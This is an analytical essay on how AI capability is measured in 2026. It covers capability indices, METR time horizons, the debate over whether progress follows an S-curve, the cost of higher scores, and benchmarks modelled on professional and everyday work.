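The factor may or may not reflect something like general intelligence. Epoch's analysis describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

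When a language model's scores rise on several benchmarks in the same year, its general ability may have improved, or its developers may have trained it separately for each kind of test. Readers can't tell which from those scores alone. Researchers could find out by testing the model on a kind of task its developers didn't prepare it for.

Companies also train their models on much of the same internet text. More text about history and chemistry will raise scores in both subjects, even if knowing history doesn't help on a chemistry exam. Many benchmarks also have a similar format, a short written question with one correct answer. A model that gets better at ruling out bad options, or at giving its answer in the form the grader expects, will score higher on all of them.

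Epoch's analyst saw the Claudiness factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, where models improve across different skills because developers work on each one separately. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so that weakness is gone, but we can't tell whether Anthropic worked on mathematics separately or the gain came from a general improvement.

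The analyst gave more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills carried over freely. This evidence isn't conclusive either, since the specialised training may itself carry over well.

Scores need not level off, whether or not gains on one test carry over to others. If gains carry over very little, companies can still raise every benchmark as long as they can pay for the data and computing power to improve each skill. But models would lag at tasks that no developer had thought to train them for.

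To check whether gains carry over, a researcher could write a test of something unusual and see whether the models' scores follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they don't know what counts as unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also get more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected, so the published examples may exaggerate how often skills fail to carry over.

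### Separating size from ability

Larger language models tend to do better on most tests, as older schoolchildren do, so a statistical method that ignores size may find a "general ability" that is mostly size. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns tried to separate general ability from size, using the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks included spotting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of code draws.

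Kearns compared a new model with two existing kinds. Psychologists' factor models treat each score as a mixture of hidden abilities plus an error, but they leave out size. Computer scientists' "observational scaling laws" include size but make no allowance for error, so a model that loses marks because of a badly worded instruction appears less able. Kearns' version includes both. Each ability depends partly on size:

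ability = *w* × log(*n*) + *r*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly that ability depends on size, and *r* is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. The abilities determine the scores, apart from an error that can differ between sets of questions.

The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor that seemed to stand in for size. When Kearns included size explicitly, that factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the data better even after allowing for its complexity. The new model also predicted scores on held-out question sets more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

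This is a good reason not to read the common factor as a machine version of IQ. But size can't fully explain the factor. In one of the earlier studies that Kearns reviews, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. In another, the broadest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size, which corresponds to about half of the variation. Better data and training methods could account for much of the rest.

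If making a model larger improves it at sarcasm, logic and geometry all at once, that is also a kind of carry-over. Kearns' result gives more reason to doubt that a model that improves on one test after special training will improve on the others, because the correlations between tests come largely from differences in model size, which the special training didn't change.

The thesis is a limited guide to the latest models. Kearns notes that the method can't establish causation. All 19 sets of questions were multiple choice and came from the same benchmark, so the shared format could explain some of what they have in common. The method also requires each model's parameter count, which the leading companies rarely publish.

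### Invented languages

Researchers have come close to testing models on wholly unfamiliar tasks by inventing languages. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of several language-like systems but no examples of correct output. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (with and without its step-by-step "thinking"), the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and the base version of Meta's Llama-3-70B, which was not trained to follow instructions. None of these was a leading model in 2026. The paper also cites high benchmark scores, including 86.4% on MMLU and 92% on GSM8K, but those belong to GPT-4, an older model that the team didn't test.

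In the easier of two translation tasks, the models had to apply about 15 rules at once. The ending *-qw*, for example, marked the past tense in one system and the future tense in the other. The harder task had about 17 rules, and the correct answer was mostly numbers and punctuation marks, none of which appeared in the instructions. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

On the harder task, answers from Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were 0. Yet OLMo had scored 77% on MMLU and 88% on GSM8K. Zimmerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that at least some of the usual benchmarks lack construct validity.

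However, their main conclusion is favourable to the models. On the easier task, every model's answers were closer to the key than random strings were, and Qwen with thinking sometimes matched it exactly. They argue that a system which could only repeat familiar word patterns would not have done this.

A collapse on a harder test is weak evidence against a common factor. In the logistic formula, if a test has a steep slope and its difficulty falls between two models' abilities, one model will score high and the other almost nothing. A change in the models' order would be stronger evidence, but on the translation tasks the order was roughly what their benchmark scores would suggest. With thinking, Qwen scored 91% on a revised version of MMLU, compared with 86% without it, and thinking also improved its score on the harder task. The order did change when the models had to write a story in a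 language made of rare letter pairs. Rare pairs made up 71% of the letter pairs in OLMo's typical story, compared with 63% for Qwen with thinking and 57% for GPT-4o. But using more rare pairs is only a rough sign of following the instructions well, and five sets of results are too few to settle much.

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi et al., 2026) uses 21 existing constructed languages, including Esperanto. Models translated better to and from languages whose vocabulary comes from natural ones. The same is probably true of people, since anyone who knows Spanish has a head start in Esperanto. Models trained on translated sentences learned all eight of the languages with enough text available. A developer could therefore fix this weakness by collecting the data, as one would expect in the contingent world.

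### Why two indices disagreed about Astra

A model's score on a capability index depends on what the index's designers assume about how skills are related. The two best-known indices led to different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra in September.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses Ho and colleagues' logistic formula. Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no upper limit. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, which can differ between models because the formula accounts for difficulty. Epoch fits the formula to all the data together, so new results for other models can shift an old model's score. Some results come from developers' own reports. Epoch supplements these with its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit cherry-picking, but it warns that the index can overrate a model trained for the benchmarks.

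Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the index, which is newer than the version Artificial Analysis used for Astra's launch. Version 5.0 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights, giving 15% to a test of work on open-source software, for example, and 5% to a test of office automation.

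Astra led Epoch's index in September. Goldstuck reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, but he noted that Astra had made much stronger gains in coding-agent work and computer use.

Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, and in a weighted average those losses offset gains elsewhere. If Artificial Analysis' own version of the office automation test showed the same 23-point gain that OpenAI reported, it would add only 1.2 points to the index under the new weights. An eight-point fall on a test worth 15% of the index would cancel that.

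Epoch's formula can give a gain on one test more weight than an equal loss on another. Suppose a new model scores 60% on the imaginary hard test from earlier, up from the old model's 50%, but 85% on WinoGrande, down from 95%. The plain average doesn't change, but the formula raises the estimate of the model's ability from 3.0 to about 3.2, almost as much as if the WinoGrande score had stayed the same. Near the top of the curve, even a large difference in ability changes the score very little, so the formula treats most of the drop as error.

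The choice of tests also affects the results. Epoch's data includes FrontierMath, on which Astra did extremely well, whereas version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index has no dedicated mathematics test. Artificial Analysis now lists SciCode, AA-LCR and τ³-Banking as "legacy" evaluations. These appear to be the three tests on which Astra did worse than Sol, so the tie depended partly on tests that no longer count. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September, and the stronger Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65.

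The size of a gap on Epoch's index needs similar caution. Epoch says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A researcher could stretch the top of Epoch's scale and adjust the curves to match without changing the predicted scores or the order of the language models, but the distances between them would change.

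For someone choosing a model, the gaps between skills may matter more than the overall value. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a value of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall value of 160, but less well on the other tests. A company that needs a model for customer support would learn little from either number, and more from results on customer support.

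## Whether progress is slowing

The logistic formula Epoch uses for its index also explains why gains on an old test shrink even when models improve at a constant pace. Suppose a test has a slope of 1 and the best model starts two units of ability below its difficulty. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The last three gains are 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress seems to slow by two-thirds even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

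By 2025, models had almost no room left to improve on MMLU. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the highest score a model could honestly earn at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. He reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) mistakenly treats the shrinking gains on MMLU as evidence of diminishing returns on research. It notes that models gained 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

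The formula can convert those points back into ability. If guessing earns 25% and the ceiling is 93%, ability rose by about 1.0 unit from GPT-3 (43.9%) to Gopher (60%) and by about 0.9 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, even though the earlier step added 16.1 points and the later one only 3.8. The fall in points alone is therefore no evidence of a slowdown. These figures don't prove that progress held steady either, because the later step took somewhat longer and would shrink to 0.6 units if the ceiling were 95%.

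New tests produce the opposite error, making steady progress look like a leap, if their tasks are all about equally hard and just beyond the best model's ability. With a slope of 4 and a difficulty one unit above the best model's ability, the score rises from 2% to 50% to 98% in two years, while ability rises by one unit a year.

FrontierMath's hardest tier looks like a case of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Over roughly the same months, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about nine points, only a little faster than usual. Some of the FrontierMath gain was Anthropic catching up, since Opus 4.5 was about three points behind the leader on the index when it came out.

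### What the trend lines show

To see whether progress is slowing, researchers need a measure that models don't max out after two or three years. The two most widely cited are Epoch's index and METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15.

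Progress among the record-holders since then shows no sign of slowing. OpenAI's o1-mini had a value of 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 had 150.0 in August 2025 and Fable 5 had 162.5 in June 2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year up to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year after it. The rate looks steady partly because of the formula's assumptions, which set the spacing of the scale, but a complete stall would show up on any spacing.

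One such stall began in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. The index gave better evidence of a plateau in February 2024 than at any time since, but the pace nearly doubled soon afterwards. A shorter pause followed Fable 5, which none of July's releases beat, but GPT-6 Astra led the index by September.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more strictly, using the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each trend, checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines predicted later results best, one for reasoning models and one for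 the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training their models for. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. The method also has limited ability to detect a slowdown, because only two of the eight curves could bend downwards and none could level off at a ceiling.

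METR's time horizons grow exponentially, so they have risen even faster than the index suggests to a casual reader. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. By the start of 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. A separate reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1.

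Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these values from METR's data file in October. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

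Between December and February, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. The intervals are too wide for the first result to show rapid progress or the second to show a stall.

The ranges around METR's estimates are wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. To measure a model, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. The estimate is now 12 hours, probably because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. At the recent pace, that difference amounts to about five weeks of progress, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

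On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. It had logged no further updates by early October, so the chart can't show whether the trend continued through the summer and autumn of 2026. METR (2026) says it must build much longer tasks, but these are expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take the weeks off.

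### The S-curve dispute

Growth can look exponential for a long time and then level off. Cases in an epidemic, for example, keep doubling until few people are left to infect. The result is an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve. It gets steeper until the inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data might be following an S-curve. They fitted one to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had said that any such point was far in the future. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

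That gap comes largely from how Ge and colleagues measured the error. They fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fits its line to their logarithms. Without logarithms, only the longest horizons affect the fit much. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at eight minutes instead of four would have a squared error of 16 for that model, but one that put GPT-5's at 198 minutes instead of 180 would have an error of 324. A curve can therefore be badly wrong about the early years and still have the smaller total error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

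Their more interesting model treats a language model's horizon as a product of two things:

horizon = *c*₁ × base × (1 + *c*₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is what the model can do without working through the problem first, "reasoning" is what that extra step adds, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time. The fit places the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and projects the one for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

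Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves, with inflection points spread out over time, keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then stops. A long exponential trend could therefore consist of several technologies, each of which took over as the one before it levelled off. On this view, continued progress depends on someone finding another improvement as large as reasoning, and they don't try to answer whether anyone will.

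The fit statistics give this model little support. When Ge and colleagues let both parts grow exponentially, the squared error was 2,875, over eight times that of METR's curve. METR's curve is the special case of that model in which reasoning adds nothing, so a fit that minimised squared error would have done at least as well as METR's. The error is larger because the fitting method optimised something other than this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call continued exponential growth plausible, although a later version for the machine learning conference ICML has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

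The simple S-curve failed within weeks of the paper, when Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours. METR's enlarged task set gives GPT-5 roughly three hours, which would raise that limit to about six.

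In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a "hall of fame" of S-curves announced too early. His other examples are UN forecasts that falling birth rates were about to level off and forecasts that solar power's growth would slow. He agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but says this is no reason to think it ends just when someone analyses it.

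Alexander suggests that people who don't claim to understand what drives the trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this default, a trend that has run for *T* years has a 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Counted from 2019, the trend had run for seven years, so the chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

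The answer depends on when the trend began. Ge and colleagues would presumably date it from the first reasoning models, 20 months before Alexander wrote. Alexander's rule then gives a 55% chance that the trend will end within two years. The rule is a good reply to anyone who is sure that progress is about to stop, but it can't determine which trend people should measure.

### Why early data can't tell the curves apart

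The problem is mathematical, and better statistics won't remove it. An S-curve has the formula

*h* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the date of the inflection point. Well before *t*₀, this is almost the same as the exponential *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing the S-curve by that exponential gives exactly 1 − *h*/*K*. At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is therefore only 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

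METR's interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from about half the estimate to about twice it, which is too wide to reveal a 10% departure from exponential growth. If the horizon starts out doubling every 4.3 months, an S-curve takes about 14 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half, its inflection point. A trend could therefore be little more than a year from that point and still look exponential.

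Early data can't show where the ceiling is either. Doubling the ceiling *K* and moving the midpoint *t*₀ one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve, which is that tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. But an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would show no slowdown yet, so METR goes too far when it also calls the S-curve a poor fit because it sees no slowdown.

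The LessWrong reanalysis confirms this with real results. It fitted four curve shapes about equally well to METR's data from the models in its enlarged set. Models would reach a 50% horizon of one month around September 2028 with plain exponential growth and in November 2027 with one kind of accelerating growth, but would almost never reach it with the S-curve. METR staff replied that data from older models, back to GPT-2, might rule out some shapes, but adding it changed little.

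The causes of growth are a better guide to future progress than the shape of the curve. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies have been using their computing power. They started with a tiny share for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very fast. A rise from 1% to 50%, for example, would be a fiftyfold increase that no company could repeat. Once the share is sizeable, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

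GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence against a slowdown. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on tasks it had to answer without any written reasoning, and found that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the tasks differ from METR's and Astra scored close to the maximum on them. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that what models can do without written reasoning levelled off in late 2024.

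### The plateau of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many commentators concluded that progress had stalled. Sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Cal Newport found an eager audience. Wildeford's *GPT-5* explains that people were comparing the model with earlier OpenAI models. GPT-3 was the first of the series to be really useful, GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help with programming, and o3, which OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024, had results far beyond what people expected at the time. After that, most releases were small steps.

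The index shows why GPT-5 seemed like a small step too. GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points above o3, which had come out less than four months earlier, but 23.8 points above GPT-4. People expected it to bring a leap like GPT-4's, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 in several models with other names.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case that by August models would succeed half the time on tasks that take people eight hours (a 50% horizon of eight hours). Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that they were nowhere near it. But the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought this faster pace might be a one-time gain from o3, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

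Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He did not think AI had reached the top of an S-curve, and he took a year of progress on or above the trend as evidence against it. One reader suggested that OpenAI might have aimed to make GPT-5 cheap to run instead of as impressive as possible. Greenblatt answered on Redwood Research's blog that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write it up.

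The people who announced a plateau were wrong by both of the main measures. The index rose 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, the same pace as before. Greenblatt's forecast held up better, though it was probably too low. His doubling time of 170 days, starting from GPT-5's roughly three hours on METR's newer task set, gives a little over six hours for February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours includes his figure. The eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025 arrived about six months late.

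Greenblatt also noticed that pre-training seemed to be producing smaller gains than it used to, which is part of what the scaling sceptics had claimed. The index supports this, since models without reasoning improved less than half as fast as models with it. Pre-training was weakening as a source of progress in August 2025, but the people who noticed this were wrong to assume that nothing would replace it.

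### What a better score costs

A company can also keep a trend going by spending more on each answer. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that METR's trend may mostly reflect this. Once a model makes few enough mistakes for extra running time to help, its time horizon can grow simply because people let it run longer. But the paper accepts that weaker models can get worse on long runs because their errors build up. Being able to use the extra time is therefore an improvement in the model, but it accounts for only part of the gain.

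Further gains by the top models appear to be expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on its Intelligence Index at a cost of $2.34 per task. Fable 5.1 scored 65 at $2.72, and at maximum effort it scored 66 at $3.76. The first two extra points therefore added 38 cents per task, and the third added $1.04. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as much text, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%.

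Safeguards account for some of the cost. When Fable 5's safety filters pass a request to an older model, the customer still pays for it. The Decoder reports that this rerouting happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.

Matching last year's best performance keeps getting cheaper. GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, scored 149.3 on Epoch's index in March 2026, about the same as GPT-5 had scored seven months earlier. If higher scores came only from more computing power, small models should not catch up this quickly. Comparing old and new models at the same cost per task would show how much of each gain comes from the model rather than from higher spending, but the best-known charts plot only the highest score, regardless of cost.

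### The old kind of test runs out

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared the usual recipe for a reasoning test "obsolete". The recipe was to write plain-text questions that are easy to grade, that human experts can solve within several hours, and that models can't solve. GPQA was a typical example and lasted unusually long. Epoch thinks test-makers now have to give up at least one of these four features.

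The easiest option is to stop limiting tasks to plain text. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch had no proper human baseline, but its informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks are another option, although models already do well on some of them. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one test of keeping track of a very long text, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI sees more promise in having a model play a long series of card games such as Magic: The Gathering, to find out whether it improves with practice as people do. Two months later, Epoch launched a test of this kind using a complex board game, and the first results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience.

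Tests can also include work that is hard to grade, using judges from fields where people already assess each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same rules as human ones. Epoch suggests doing the same with law reviews, short-story contests and prizes for the best conference paper.

Tests that rely on prize committees or judges' opinions make it harder to tell whether progress is slowing. A prize committee meets once a year and may change its members, and a judge's opinion of a story is much noisier than a score from an answer key. Test-makers also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on each new test start low whatever the trend. If progress slows in 2027, researchers may take longer to notice than they would have in 2024, when they could test every new model on a few hundred short questions in an afternoon.

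The remaining option is to drop the requirement that people can do the task. Besides open mathematics problems, Epoch recommends tasks in which a model tries to make something as good as possible, such as speeding up a computer program. Some of these have a human record, but a model's score can keep rising past it.

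## Whether test gains show up in real work

The same model can score very differently on the tests that come closest to real jobs. Two of these tests came out on 2 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on OpenAI's test of everyday errands, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. It scored 9.6% on a test of professional assignments from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

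A test question usually contains everything a model needs to answer it, but a request at work seldom does. Suppose a client emails his accountant, "Can you sort out the tax before Friday?" She has to work out which tax he means, notice that two invoices are missing and ring a supplier who doesn't pick up. She may also realise that his real worry is whether he can pay his staff this month. There is no answer key for any of this, and a mistake may not be found until an audit two years later.

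Lee points out that at work, one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree even afterwards about whether someone did the job well. He thinks the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly diverge from the ones people care about, partly because even human workers are hard to judge on long projects.

An average score also gives every mistake the same weight. An accountant who files 99 returns correctly but sends the hundredth client's refund to a stranger has a 99% success rate and may still lose her job.

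### Twenty steps at 95%

Small errors add up over a long job. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing the job correctly. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To finish 90% of jobs correctly, the model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which means cutting its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

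A model could score 95% on a test of single steps but 36% on a test of whole jobs. This partly explains why a model's 80% time horizon is so much shorter than its 50% horizon.

A model that checks its work would do better than this calculation implies. If it caught and fixed half of its mistakes, it would get 97.5% of steps right and finish 60% of jobs. Mistakes also tend to cluster in the same jobs, which leaves more jobs free of mistakes at the same overall error rate. For example, a model that misreads the instructions for a job may get nearly every step of it wrong.

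Even a much better model may need close supervision. According to OpenAI figures reported by Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. If those scores are roughly success rates, someone who gives Astra ten such tasks should expect two or three failures and won't know in advance which tasks to check.

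### Tests modelled on work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on office work from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks. In one, the model acts as an account manager preparing a price quote for medical equipment that meets World Health Organization standards. An expert in the occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

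The win rate of OpenAI's models in these comparisons rose from roughly 10% to 35% in the year before the test came out, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases and called a tie in another 14%.

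That result may be closer to the ceiling than it looks, because experts often disagree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites an agreement rate of 71% on a subset of the tasks. If there are no ties and two experts independently pick the better work with the same probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.71 when *p* is about 0.82, so even a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of the comparisons.

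Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Judges decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met that standard on 4% of the projects.

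Some of those failures may be due to the software. Brand and Burnham point out that popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the test's Linux computers, and that in one set-up the models relied on a video generator that garbles text. Early runs also had a one-hour limit. But the organisers had extended the limit and installed more software by the time they tested Opus 4.5, and it still scored only 4%.

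SemiAnalysis built GDPx, its November test, to replace GDPval. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, trading, law and finance, and gives a model eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%. Under30CEO describes a finance example in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. All fields count equally, so leaving out law and finance would raise Opus 5.5's average only to about 15%.

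Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the GDPx tasks. They have a commercial reason to write tasks that models fail, since failures suggest that models need more training data. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose tasks passed its quality checks on the first try. Those checks should catch broken tasks, but a sound task can still be harder than most of the work in its field. Future gains on GDPx will also call for some caution, because AI companies may buy similar tasks from the same start-ups and train on them.

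Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. According to Tamindir, Astra comes first if the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) are left out. SemiAnalysis attributes Carbon's lead in biology to its looser filters. A score with the filters on reflects what customers would get but understates what the model itself can do.

OpenAI's everyday-task test, LifeVal, began with a survey of 3,995 people about where they most wanted an assistant's help. About 100 users then wrote tasks they understood well and checklists for grading the results. Astra scored 80%, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists Astra's scores on five example tasks, from 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes to 100% for finding a family a new home. All five are well above its overall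 score, so Astra must have done much worse on some tasks that OpenAI didn't show.

IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* notes that OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error, so outsiders can't fully check Astra's gain on LifeVal. OpenAI also said that it had spent a year using LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models. That is good for people who need help with errands the benchmark covers, such as finding a kindergarten, but it makes Astra's gain weaker evidence about errands it doesn't cover.

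| Test | Work | Grading | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, 7 hours on average for a person | Expert compares it with a professional's work | 74% wins or ties (February) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, 2 hours on average | Language model applies a checklist | 30% (February) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, 29 hours on average | People compare it with the freelancer's work | 4% (February) |
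| GDPx | 11 professional and technical fields | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others | 12% (November) |
| LifeVal | Everyday errands | Checklists written by users | 80% (November) |

### How one model can score 80% and 9.6%

The length of the tasks can't be the whole explanation. GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, yet the best score on GDPval was more than twice as high.

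How much the model has to find out for itself probably matters more. GDPval supplies the relevant documents with the task, except for what the model can look up online. APEX-Agents mixes them with half-finished projects and files about other clients. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for supplying the documents, because gathering the facts is a large part of many jobs.

Partial credit also makes a big difference to scores. If a parent lists 20 things a kindergarten must have and the model finds one that has 16 of them, the model scores 80% on a checklist. A report on a company takeover with 16 correct figures out of 20 would fail if every figure had to be right. LifeVal's score of 93.1% for finding a kindergarten suggests that its graders give partial credit. GDPx uses both methods, depending on the field, according to MeNow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*.

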